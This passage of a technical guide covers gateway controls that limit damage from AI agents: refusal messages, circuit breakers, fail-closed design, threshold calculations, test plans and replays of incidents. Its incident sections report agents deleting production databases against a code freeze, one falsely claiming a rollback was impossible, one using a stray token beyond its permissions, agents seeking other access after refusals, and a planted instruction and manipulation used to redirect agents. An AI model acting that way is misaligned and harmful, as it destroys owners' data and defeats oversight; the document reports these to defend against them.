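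The message must first state whether the write happened. Joshi recommends different wording for calls that did not run, calls that did not finish and calls whose outcome is unknown. If the gateway reports an uncertain refund as "failed", the agent may issue it again. A gateway in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) answers blocked writes with the error `writes_disabled` and code 403 ("forbidden"), which indicates to the model that nothing changed. Code 403 also suits a firm stop better than 429, which suggests that the agent can retry.

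For the agent with 80 tickets, the gateway could return:

```
{
  "status": 403,
  "error": "session_write_limit",
  "executed": false,
  "retry": false,
  "rule": "TICKETS-SESSION-1",
  "next_step": "Stop updating tickets. Call report_to_staff
                with this rule name and the unfinished work."
}
```

The rule name helps whoever receives the report. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), an airline agent whose booking was blocked passed the customer to a human and included the rule's identifier in its summary. The agent must also be able to take the next step. NOMOS, which turns written policies into rules for tool calls, once drafted a rule that blocked customer lookups until the agent had authenticated the customer, but the agent needed those lookups for authentication. The software detected the mistake before using the rule, and found the same pattern in 4 of 53 draft rules for retail.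 A pause that blocked `report_to_staff` would create the same problem for the support agent.

Clear refusals reduce retries but don't end them. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested three kinds of refusal on 70 attack cases:

| Refusal | Cases with repeated refusals | User's task completed after a refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explains which condition failed | 56% | 50% |
| "Tool call denied" | 70% | 33% |
| No message | 77% | 35% |

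Sankar and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Naming the broken rule and adding a hint reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, and the agents later completed 9.1 per cent of the refused actions properly, up from 5.5 per cent. Some models do not correct their calls even after a precise message. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), one model sent the same faulty call four times, although the refusal named the missing fields.

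The agent's program should therefore end the task and send the report if the model does not do so after receiving `"retry": false`. The gateway can pause any session that keeps sending refused writes.

A detailed refusal can also help an attacker. PayPal's gateway gives the same "not found" reply whether a model doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to use it, and records the real reason in its own logs. The shop's message is a compromise that names the rule but not its threshold.

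### Circuit breakers

Rate limits and caps respond to what an agent does. A circuit breaker responds to failures in the system that receives its calls, and has three states:

| State | What the gateway does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Forwards calls normally | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | Refuses calls immediately | After a waiting period, it becomes half-open |
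| Half-open | Forwards one test call | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it again |

*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) opens the breaker after five failures in 30 seconds. In tests with deliberate faults, this reduced the average number of components a failure spread through from 3.8 to 0.4. With this setting, if the payment service timed out on five refunds in 20 seconds, the shop's gateway would immediately refuse the sixth. The agent would avoid another wait and, more importantly, the shop would avoid another refund with an unknown outcome.

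The waiting period keeps the breaker from switching rapidly between open and closed when a service is unstable. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends restoring traffic gradually after a successful test call, to avoid overwhelming a service that has just recovered. For refunds, the test call should be a new refund with an idempotency key, because a balance lookup, though safer, might succeed while refunds still fail.

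Each service needs its own breaker, as in *EffGen* (2026), so that ticket updates can continue while the payment service is down. The gateway should not count its own refusals as failures. Otherwise, one looping agent that hits its limit five times could open the breaker and stop the other 39 copies.

A breaker that checks only error codes will miss some faults. *Compound AI System Reliability* warns that most failures in AI components return a success code with poor content. The shop has a similar risk if the payment service reports success for refunds that never appear in its ledger, so the gateway should regularly compare reported refunds with the ledger.

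### When the gateway itself breaks

A broken gateway can fail closed, refusing calls until someone repairs it, or fail open, letting them pass unchecked. PayPal chooses separately for each component:

| Failure | What PayPal's gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that checks requests is down | Rejects the request |
| An access rule cannot be evaluated | Denies the request |
| A spending rule cannot be evaluated | Denies the request, or only logs the error if the rule is in shadow mode |
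| A required check for sensitive data cannot finish | Does not send the request |
| The settings are invalid at startup | Refuses to start |
| A policy update fails to load | Keeps the last working version |
| The metrics service is down | Lets traffic continue |

Access and spending rules fail closed because, as Sasidharan and colleagues argue, a rule that silently lapses during an outage isn't a rule. Metrics fail open because losing some measurements does less harm than stopping work.

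The case against failing closed is that a small fault can stop everything. If the gateway's policy service crashes, every agent behind the gateway stops, including any agent meant to restart crashed services, because that agent needs a working gateway to make the repair.

One option is to make such outages rare. PayPal runs its gateway in several regions and, during an update, starts a full new set of checking services before stopping the old ones. It reports 99.999 per cent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

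The potential losses also favour failing closed for refunds. The support agent pays about one refund an hour, so an hour's outage would delay about one $30 refund. If the gateway failed open while the agent was paying a refund every two seconds, the shop could lose $54,000 in an hour unless the payment service had its own limit. An attacker who learned that the gateway failed open would also have a reason to crash it. Ticket updates are easier to reverse, so the shop could let them continue under a low limit stored on each replica.

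Repair work needs a separate emergency route rather than a main gateway that fails open. A second, simpler gateway could offer only the restart tool, allow three restarts an hour and accept a credential that a person issues for each incident. Staff should also keep their own access to the servers so they can make repairs without an agent.

Keeping the last working policy is also risky because, if an update fails to load, the gateway continues to apply the old rules even after staff have lowered the refund cap or switched off a faulty agent. PayPal's system shows administrators both the version they saved and the version the gateway is enforcing. Anyone who stops an agent in an emergency should check the enforced version before assuming the agent has stopped.

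## Setting the thresholds and testing them

The limits given so far for the support agent are only examples. To choose real ones, an operator has to know how much damage the agent could do before someone stops it.

### One bound for all the controls

For a token bucket with burst size b and refill rate r, the earlier bound on damage was

harm ≤ h × (b + rT)

A maximum on each write, such as one ticket per call or $100 per refund, sets h. The rate limit sets b and r, while the alerts and the stopping procedure determine T. A cap on the total holds however long T is.

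For ticket updates, h is one ticket to repair. With r at 3 updates a minute and b at 20 updates, the support agent can damage at most 20 + 3 × 30 = 110 tickets if a person stops it after 30 minutes. If an alert makes the gateway pause the agent after 5 minutes, the maximum is 20 + 3 × 5 = 35 tickets.

T is easy to underestimate. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an agent system whose worst failures gave no usable error message and took people between 13 hours and 60 days to notice. The shop's bound would be 2,360 tickets after 13 hours and about 259,000 after 60 days, far more than the 40,000 tickets it has. These failures all come from one system, and staff would probably notice a loop sooner, but a shop that has never timed its response has no basis for assuming 30 minutes. A cap of 1,500 ticket updates a day would limit the damage from a fault that nobody notices until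 the next morning.

The bound is useless if h is unlimited. If `issue_refund` accepts any amount, even a bucket that holds a single permit allows a refund that could empty the account. The operator should therefore set h to a maximum that software enforces, which for refunds is the $100 cap rather than the $30 average. Indirect effects count too, so if a ticket update can trigger a refund through an old rule, the update's h includes that refund.

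The formula also assumes that each write adds the same amount of harm. Restarting one of a website's servers may do no harm, but restarting all of them takes the site down. A restart tool therefore also needs a minimum number of servers that must stay running, like the one AWS added after its S3 outage.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm instead of the worst case. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius, meaning the records, accounts or dollars the action can reach. Severity falls as recoverability rises. Recoverability is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If those chances are 80 and 90 per cent, recoverability is 72 per cent and 28 per cent of the harm remains. This estimate can help a company decide which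 agent to fix first. The worst-case bound is a better basis for a limit because it doesn't need probabilities, which nobody has reliably for a new agent and which an attacker can change.

### From repairable damage to a limit

The operator should set thresholds by starting from how much damage the system's owner can repair. Schulman and Perot (2018) describe a similar order for a safety service that Google has run since 2009 to check its automated tools. Engineers list the workflows that change production systems, work out the blast radius of each, and then add sanity checks and rate limits.

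If D is the most damage the owner can repair, rearranging the bound gives the highest safe refill rate:

r = (D/h − b) / T

Suppose the shop's two support clerks can check and correct 120 tickets in an afternoon. The largest legitimate burst is 20 updates, and staff need 30 minutes to stop the agent. The highest safe rate is then (120 − 20)/30, or 3.3 updates a minute, which the support manager rounds down to 3.

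Larger companies may already have figures for D in their risk documents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) derives a damage ceiling for each agent from such documents and deducts from it before each action. A sub-agent starts with its parent's usage already deducted, so an agent cannot get a new ceiling by creating more agents.

### Checking the limit against normal work

The operator then checks whether normal work fits within the limit. Suppose the shop's logs for the past month show the following numbers of ticket updates:

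| Window | Median | 99th percentile | Highest | Most the bucket allows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 0 | 9 | 18 | 23 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 30 | 44 | 50 |
| 1 hour | 38 | 115 | 120 | 200 |

The limit leaves room at all three window lengths. Checking only the hourly figures could have missed a burst, since an agent that makes 60 updates in one minute and none for the rest of the hour also stays below 200. Even checking several window lengths can miss a burst that is split between two windows. For an exact check, the operator can run the logged times through the token-bucket code and count the refusals.

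Staff should remove known faults from the logs before using them, because an old loop would make a loose limit look necessary. Cloudflare's *Find appropriate rate limit* recommends trying the limit on ordinary traffic and then on a known attack or peak. The shop could add its two-second loop to a copy of the log and check that the bucket refuses most of the loop's updates.

The right percentile depends on whether the operator counts time windows or sessions. A day has 144 ten-minute windows, so a limit at the 99th percentile of windows would refuse legitimate work in one or two of them each day. At the 99.9th percentile, this would happen about once a week. Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection*, which recommends limits for web services, instead groups a week of requests by session. Cloudflare explains that a 90th percentile of 83 means 90 per cent of sessions peaked below 83 requests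 in ten minutes. With 40 sessions a day, a limit of 83 would interrupt about four of them.

Cloudflare also warns that relying on a single percentile may block legitimate users, and recommends an overall figure that accounts for variation between sessions. Some products still use a single percentile by default. Akto, an agent security company, sets limits 20 per cent above the 75th percentile of two days of traffic. If those two days were a weekend, the limit could be too low for the shop's Monday complaints.

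A limit that follows past traffic can also rise too far. Uber updates its rate limits automatically from historical traffic, which suits services whose main risk is overload. But a thief could gradually raise such a limit on an agent's writes, just as he could raise a moving average. The shop can let software adjust the limit within a range, but the maximum should remain the rate calculated from how much damage the shop can repair.

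### Why averages mislead

The support agent makes about 1,000 ticket updates a day, an average of 0.7 a minute, but the busiest minute in the log had 18. A limit of one a minute would therefore be too low, even though it is above the average. Agents tend to work in bursts because they wait for customers, approvals and other systems. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses a day of records from three deployed agents, covering nearly 179,000 sessions. The sessions spent far more time idle than working.

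Bursts also tend to come close together. One measure of burstiness is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. Evenly spaced requests score 0 and independent random arrivals score 1. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that traffic to most language models scored above 1 and that busy periods often followed other busy periods. The paper measured requests to models, but an agent's writes depend on its model calls, so they probably cluster too.

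Clustering affects the choice of b. If the support agent sends 20 updates at once and another 20 five minutes later, the bucket has refilled to only 15 and the gateway refuses five of the second group. A log of averages would not show this, so the gateway should log the exact time of each write. *FineServe* (2026) similarly criticizes traffic models that use 20-minute windows, which capture the general rate but miss short bursts.

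### When the safe limit is below normal use

The calculation sometimes gives a limit that is too low for the agent's normal work. Suppose the shop can absorb $500 in bad refunds overnight, when a fault could go unnoticed for eight hours. At $100 each, that is five refunds. With a burst size of two, the highest safe rate is (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375 refunds an hour, or one every 2 hours 40 minutes, but the agent normally issues about one an hour.

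The shop can lower h by having the gateway allow only refunds of up to $40 at night. Larger refunds wait for approval in the morning. $500 then covers 12 refunds, and the safe rate rises to (12 − 2)/8, or 1.25 an hour, which is just above normal use.

Shortening T has a similar effect. If an alert wakes someone who can stop the agent within an hour, the shop can allow three refunds an hour at the original $100 maximum. But frequent false alarms would cause alert fatigue and lengthen T again.

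An agent can do a large job in batches. If it has to close 600 old tickets, it can close them in six batches of 100, with a clerk checking a sample of each batch before releasing the next. A mistake that the clerk catches in the first batch then affects at most 100 tickets, however fast the agent works.

If none of these changes is enough, a person has to approve each write. That may be practical for 25 refunds a day but not for 1,000 ticket updates, which the shop should give to people or narrower software. Raising D until the limit fits would only hide damage that the shop cannot repair.

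### From a dry run to enforcement

PayPal introduces a new spending rule in stages. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, an administrator can first do a dry run, which applies the draft rule to spending already recorded in the current day, week or month. The rule then runs in shadow mode on real traffic, and PayPal turns on enforcement once staff understand the rule's effect. It can also try the rule on a small group for a fixed period before applying it to everyone.

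Recording and enforcement have separate switches, so turning off enforcement does not stop the recording. Rules are enabled by default, because a cap that someone forgot to enable would silently do nothing. PayPal also checks that each person's monthly cap is higher than their weekly cap, and that the weekly cap is higher than the daily one.

For the shop's $1,500 refund cap, a dry run on the last 24 hours of refunds would take seconds and could reveal a large mistake, such as a cap entered in cents. Shadow mode takes longer but tests the cap on new refunds as they arrive. It should run for at least two weeks, to include two Mondays, and longer if the shop has a month-end rush.

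Shadow mode doesn't protect the shop, so a looser limit should stay in force while it runs. Progress' *Safe rollout strategy for rate limiting*, written for an MCP server, suggests starting with generous values, such as 20 requests a second with a burst of 40, and adjusting them after 24 hours of monitoring. For the support agent, 20 a second would allow 72,000 ticket updates an hour, more than the shop has tickets. The shop has to base its temporary limit on its own damage calculation. The limit could be 300 updates an hour, for example, while a clerk watches the agent.

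Before looking at the shadow data, staff should decide what result would justify enforcement, since the people who built a control usually want to switch it on. The shop might require that the rule would have refused at most one in 1,000 legitimate updates and that staff have explained every refusal. Because shadow mode doesn't actually block updates, the shop still has to test separately how the agent reacts to a real refusal.

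Wu followed this approach with a detector that checks an agent system's reports for invented content. In its first shadow run, the detector wrongly flagged star ratings that were repeated across many reports. Wu corrected the rule, and the detector raised no alerts for the next 26 days. Before turning on enforcement, Wu found that the program never loaded the file containing the switch, so turning it on would have had no effect. Even after that repair, the detector's findings had no effect for a day because they arrived after the system had prepared the request for a quality score. During that time, the daily report incorrectly listed them as affecting the score.

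Wu tested a content detector on one system, but a rate limit can be disconnected in the same ways. After turning on enforcement, the operator should send one harmless write over the limit and confirm that the gateway refuses it.

### Temporary increases

Suppose the shop needs to move 6,000 old tickets into new categories on a Saturday night. At 3 updates a minute, the job would take about 33 hours. At 20 a minute it would take five hours, but the agent could damage up to 620 tickets in 30 minutes instead of 110. If a clerk watches the job and can stop it within five minutes, the agent could damage at most 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 tickets, which is close to the usual 110.

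The increase should apply only to this job's session and to `update_ticket`, with a total of 6,000 updates. A named owner should request it and watch the job, and someone else should approve it. At 6 a.m. on Sunday the gateway should restore the old limit automatically, even if the job is unfinished. If someone has to remember to restore it, the higher limit may still be in place months later.

PayPal's spending controls have most of these features. Sasidharan and colleagues describe larger allowances that expire automatically, trials with fixed dates, and lists of named people who get early access to a model under their own spending limits. In a trial with several levels of cap, an exception moves a person to the next level rather than removing the cap. The shop should do the same for migrations, because without a cap there would be no limit on the damage a migration could do.

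### A test plan

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of requirements that developers and auditors can test. Its chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, calls for tests of runaway loops, exhausted budgets and partial failures. It also requires limits on the total actions a group of agents can take and a way to shut them all down within a set time. The operator still has to choose the numbers and define the expected result of each test.

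The tests below use the support agent's settings in a test system with copies of the gateway, ticket system and payment service. Each test begins with an idle agent, full buckets and unused budgets.

| Fault | How to inject it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Request one update every two seconds, each for a different ticket | 34 updates pass. The 150th request, just before five minutes, triggers an alert that pauses the session, and nothing passes afterwards |
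| Burst | Send 35 updates within one second | 20 pass, and the gateway refuses 15 and gives a time to retry |
| Parallel sessions | Have 40 sessions send five updates each at the same moment, through every gateway replica | 20 pass in total, and the gateway refuses 180 |
| Oversized batch | Send one request that closes 2,000 tickets | The gateway refuses it without suggesting a retry, and no ticket changes |
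| Lost counter store | Disconnect the gateway from its counters for ten minutes while sending refunds and ticket updates | The gateway refuses every refund, allows ticket updates only at the low limit stored on each replica, and alerts staff. After reconnection, the day's refund total is unchanged |
| Late cost feed | Withhold the model supplier's usage figures while the agent works on a $10 budget | 50 calls pass with $0.20 reserved for each, and the gateway refuses the next. At $0.11 a call, the real cost is $5.50 |

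The loop uses a different ticket each time because the limit of five updates per ticket would otherwise stop it first. In the last test the agent stops early, which is the safe result. If the agent continued past 50 calls, the gateway would be releasing reserved money before the cost of the calls was known.

The auditor should count successful writes in the ticket and payment systems as well as in the gateway's log. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a safety layer for agents on personal computers, reports a similar burst test. With a limit of 30 calls a minute, the software allowed the first 30 of 35 calls and refused the other five. A separate audit log recorded the same result. The test used one tool and one session, so it could not have revealed a fault in a shared counter.

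Jarmak recommends several checks to make such tests more convincing. The auditor writes down the expected result before injecting the fault, then confirms that the fault happened, for example that the gateway had lost its connection to the counters. The gateway should accept all of a normal day's writes. The auditor also repeats the loop with the limits and the alert's pause switched off, and every update should then reach the ticket system. If some don't, something else is stopping them, and the original result proves little.

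The tests need more than one run, because a system may recover well from its first failure and badly from its third. Jarmak also recommends disabling each component that a control depends on. One of Jarmak's own controls, meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, stopped blocking them when a program it needed was missing. For the shop, this means repeating the tests with the alert, policy and token services disabled one at a time, and again after any change to the gateway or its limits.

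### What to measure afterwards

| Measure | How to calculate it | Goal for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | Legitimate writes refused, divided by all legitimate writes attempted | At most 1 in 1,000 ticket updates |
| Overshoot | The highest total in the payment service's records, minus the cap | $0 for refunds |
| Time to stop | Time from the first bad write to the last write that reaches its target | At most the T used to set the limit |
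| Unlogged writes | Writes under the agent's accounts in the target systems that do not appear in the gateway's log | None |

A small sample can make false refusals look rarer than they are. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, reports that its default settings blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The true rate could still be almost 6 per cent, which would mean nearly 60 wrongly refused ticket updates a day at the shop. At the strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of the 50. Most of those errors came from a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections rather than on agents' actions. A rate limit produces different errors, so the shop has to measure how often its own limits block legitimate updates.

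Overshoot has to be measured from the payment service's records, because a gateway that failed to count a refund would also leave it out of its own total. If those records show $1,560 in refunds over any 24-hour period, refunds have exceeded the $1,500 cap by $60, even if the gateway reports $1,470.

The best way to measure time to stop is to run drills, at least one of them at night, using a harmless fault that the person on duty does not expect. The clock starts at the first bad write, not at the alert, so that the measurement includes detection time. If three drills take 12, 18 and 41 minutes, the shop should set T to at least 41 minutes rather than the average of 24. At 3 updates a minute, the bound becomes 143 tickets, more than the two clerks can repair, so the shop has to lower the rate to 2.4 a minute or respond faster. Drills also give staff practice with the stopping procedure.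 Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends fully testing recovery methods before an emergency, and describes a YouTube outage in which a risky attempt to reduce load made the failure spread.

To find unlogged writes, the shop can match the production system's records against the gateway's log every day by request identifier. An unmatched write means that either the gateway lost a log entry or someone found a way around the gateway. In the second case, none of the limits applied to the write, so staff should treat even one unmatched write as an incident until they have explained it.

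A month without refusals is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the shop's agent behaved well or that the limit was disconnected. Wu's detector similarly raised no alerts in the 12 days after it began enforcing, so Wu reported its precision as undefined rather than perfect. Each week, staff could send a harmless write that exceeds the limit and check whether it is refused.

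## Checking the controls against recorded failures

A test plan covers only the faults its author thought of, and recorded incidents can reveal others. An operator can replay an incident on paper by applying the gateway's rules to each call the agent made. This shows when a rule would have triggered and how much damage the agent had done by then. The table replays four incidents this way.

| Incident | What the agent did | First of the controls to stop it | Damage by then |
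|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company, reported in September 2026 | Made over 15,000 paid calls in under an hour | A $500 budget cap, after about 36 seconds | $500, plus any wrong changes to billing records |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a database during a code freeze | A write limit of zero, at the first write | None |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleted a database and its snapshots with one command | None | The whole database |
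| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a storage volume with one call | None | The database and the backups beside it |

### A $50,000 loop

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultants. A global financial company used an agent to look for errors in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value, an entry that stands for missing data, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. The incident, which involved no attacker, also disrupted live transactions because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases.

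If the agent spread its calls evenly over a full hour, it made about four a second at $3.33 each. A $500 cap would have stopped it after about 150 calls, or 36 seconds. If the early calls were cheaper than the later ones, the cap would have stopped it later but still at $500, provided the gateway reserved each call's cost in advance.

A rate limit of 60 calls a minute would have helped much less. It allows 3,600 calls an hour, so the loop could still have cost $12,000. With both controls, the agent would have taken two and a half minutes to reach the $500 cap.

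An alert based on the bill would probably have come too late. On AWS, according to InfoQ (2026), costs appear in the billing data a day later, but calls appear in the log within minutes. An alert based on the number of calls might have arrived after five minutes, by which time the agent had spent about $4,200.

However, the cap limits only spending, and 150 calls could include many wrong changes to billing records. Churchill recommends letting such an agent propose corrections and having a person or a second check apply them.

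### A code freeze given as an instruction

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarises three incidents in which agents deleted production data. In the earliest, the founder of the software community SaaStr was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, but the agent deleted the application's production database. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data.

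A code freeze is a write limit of zero. If the gateway enforces it, the agent can do no damage through the gateway during the freeze. In this case the freeze was only an instruction, so it depended on the agent following it. An ordinary rate limit might not have helped either, because even a limit of one write an hour allows a single command that deletes a database.

To enforce a freeze, the operator can set every write tool to refuse calls until a stated time and let only a named person lift the block. The operator should also make the agent's database login read-only for the same period, in case the agent can bypass the gateway. Finally, the operator has to hold any writes already waiting for approval when the freeze began.

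### One command that deleted the database and its snapshots

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with more than 100,000 learners. In February 2026 he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he planned to start with the site's static pages and domain records. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against putting the site on DataTalks.Club's existing infrastructure. Grigorev decided that separate setups were not worth the cost and trouble.

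Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases and lists what it manages in a state file. The agent ran `terraform destroy` with an outdated state file and deleted the production database along with its automated snapshots. Fortune (2026) traces the error to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to erase the live system instead of duplicates. Grigorev got the data back a day later from a snapshot that AWS support held internally.

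A rate limit would not have stopped the deletion, because it would have counted only one command. A budget cap would not have triggered, because deleting servers lowers the bill. An alert on the first use of `destroy` would have arrived after the deletion had begun.

A gateway could do better by counting what the command deletes. Terraform can list planned deletions before making them. The gateway could require that list and block any plan that would delete a production database, much as AWS's repaired S3 tool blocks removals that would take capacity below a minimum. This works only if Terraform runs behind the gateway, not on a laptop with the owner's AWS credentials.

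It would have been simpler to limit the agent's permissions to the new site's files and domain records, so that it could not delete the course database. Sharing the infrastructure made that limit harder to set. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev discusses why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

### One call with a token from another file

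In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS was working on a test system when its credentials did not match. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting provider Railway. The token had much broader permissions than it needed. The volume held the production database and the backups stored with it. Railway recovered the data from its own backups and then changed its interface to delay deletions.

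A rate limit above zero can't stop a single call, and here one write was enough to lose the whole database. The call might also have bypassed the gateway, since an agent with a working token can contact the provider directly. Keeping credentials in the gateway would have helped only if the company had also found and replaced this forgotten token.

Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three deletions, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. Grigorev and PocketOS were lucky that their providers had copies there.

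Deletion is also common in a larger collection of cases. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 137 incidents in which agents did real damage and attributes about half to deleted data or code (65 in the text, 69 in the chart). The chart attributes another 30 to service disruption and 29 to hidden corruption. The true share of hidden corruption may be higher, because people notice a missing database sooner than a wrong entry in one.

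### Five gaps and what covers them

The four incidents and the support agent's earlier failures point to five gaps in rate limits, budget caps and anomaly alerts:

| Gap | Example | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic write | A command that deletes a database | Narrow permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups |
| Harm that builds up below the threshold | A thief who takes $750 a day | Caps over longer periods, checks against business records and older backups |
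| Activity spread over several identities | Many stolen keys, each within its own limit | A combined limit in the target system and narrow permissions for each key |
| A write that is normal in form but wrong | A refund for a parcel that has just arrived | A check that the relevant data have not changed |
| A path outside the gateway | A token in an unrelated file | Delayed deletion and separate backups in the target system |

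Slow harm, such as the patient thief's $750 a day, requires limits over longer periods. Normal refunds total about $22,500 in 30 days, so the shop could add a rolling 30-day cap of $27,000. The thief would then reach the cap after six days, having stolen $4,500. Honest customers would also have to wait for their refunds until staff found the cause.

Corrupted data can also build up slowly. If an agent puts ten tickets a day in the wrong category and nobody notices for 60 days, every backup from the past 30 days contains some of the errors. The shop needs older backups, and the gateway's log to find and reverse the agent's 600 changes without undoing everyone else's work.

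A combined limit in the target system works even when the gateway cannot tell that several identities belong together. For example, the payment service could cap refunds from the shop's account at $1,500 a day across all its keys. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, agents that were refused a change sometimes sought other access, so an operator should not assume that an agent always uses one identity.

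An ordinary-looking write is harder to catch because it may break no rule. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security test in which Mandiant's staff manipulated a company's internal assistant into copying sensitive code to an outside GitHub account. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the address looked normal. Limiting the permission to the company's own GitHub accounts would have blocked the copy.

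### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Delayed deletion makes an item unavailable immediately but keeps it in storage for a waiting period, during which staff can restore it. The deletion can still cause an outage.

The waiting period has to be longer than the time people take to notice. ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, keeps a dropped table for only eight minutes by default. In the shop's slowest drill, staff took 41 minutes to stop the agent, which would have been too late to recover a dropped table. A waiting period of a week would cover most weekends and holidays.

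The agent also must not be able to skip the delay. In ClickHouse, adding `SYNC` to the command removes a table without the waiting period. A gateway should refuse that form, and a provider should require a separate credential for immediate deletion. The delay doesn't cover every kind of loss, because ClickHouse's documentation describes no undo for emptying a table or deleting some of its rows. The delay may also lead an agent told to free disk space to keep deleting, because its first deletions free nothing until the waiting period ends.

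Backups cover those cases if the agent cannot delete or overwrite them. They should be in a different account, under credentials that neither the agent nor its tools hold. The automated snapshots at DataTalks.Club and the backups on PocketOS's volume did not meet this condition.

Restoring a nightly backup can still lose a day's work, which for the support agent is about 1,000 ticket updates. Many databases can also log every change, which lets staff restore the last backup and replay the log up to the moment before the mistake. The operator has to check that this log exists. MySQL keeps one by default, but the closely related MariaDB does not, and PostgreSQL archives its log only if someone turns that on.

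Restoring a database does not reverse payments. If the shop restores last night's copy, today's refunds disappear from its records even though the customers have the money. The support agent might then refund them again. Before restarting the agent, staff should compare the restored orders with the payment service's ledger and mark the refunds that already went through.

### Twenty-two mistakes without an AI

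Kaya and colleagues measured how much backups and permissions matter when a mistaken command reaches a database. They published their hypotheses and main measures before running the tests. They develop a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and sell a commercial product.

In one part of the study, a script with no AI involved made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or changing every row, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Some mistakes did not apply to SQLite, which left 80 combinations of mistake and database. Of these, 68 caused permanent loss with default settings and no backup, and none did with the minimum backup that each database's documentation describes.

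The result confirms that the documented methods work, but a real company might recover less, because the researchers made each backup after loading the data and no legitimate changes followed before the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restoration, so staff should check the list of accounts afterwards.

The researchers then compared two ways of preventing loss. Least privilege let an account read, add, change and delete rows, but not drop tables or alter their structure. A denylist blocked commands that matched dangerous patterns, such as an update without a `WHERE` condition. The table gives the share of damaging cases that each method prevented on the three databases with user accounts.

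| Mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Denylist | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Running a test-system clean-up on production | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Using a form the denylist does not recognise | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

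The denylist's perfect score on mass updates is weak evidence, because the same people wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week. The zeros are more informative. Cleaning up the wrong system is an ordinary deletion by an account with permission to delete rows, so nothing about it triggered either control. Giving the agent separate accounts for the test and production systems would prevent that mistake when the task needs only the test account.

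Kaya and colleagues did not test a limit on the number of rows a command may change. Such a limit could catch many of the mass deletions that got past both controls, no matter how the command was written.

### What live agents destroyed in nine databases

In the other part of the study, small AI models worked on a simulated shop stored in nine kinds of database. The main comparison used four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They attempted 12 tasks, each phrased in three ways and repeated three times. Most tasks contained a hazard that the instructions did not mention. One task asked the agent to reduce disk usage. Another asked it to read support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction to delete cancelled orders.

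The researchers marked every fiftieth record as protected. A run counted as a permanent loss if a protected record was missing or wrongly changed and the database's own undo features could not restore it. The runs included no prepared backups. Each figure in the table is the percentage of about 432 runs that had such a loss. The last two columns leave out runs that lost only a backup copy of the orders.

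| Database | Any loss, default | Any loss, least privilege | Original records, default | Original records, least privilege |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
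| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Not applicable | 6.3% | Not applicable |

Agents damaged Cassandra about as often as the other systems. Before recovery, 14.4 per cent of its default runs had lost protected records. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and restoring those snapshots recovered every loss in the default runs. The researchers added this recovery test after their first results and ran it seconds after each mistake.

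With default settings, 215 of the 392 runs with permanent loss lost only the backup copy. Most of these came from a task that told the agent to keep five named tables and remove everything else. The backup was not on the list, so deleting it followed the instructions. In the other cases, agents deleted the backup to free disk space. A copy stored in the same database and under the same account as the original is therefore a poor backup.

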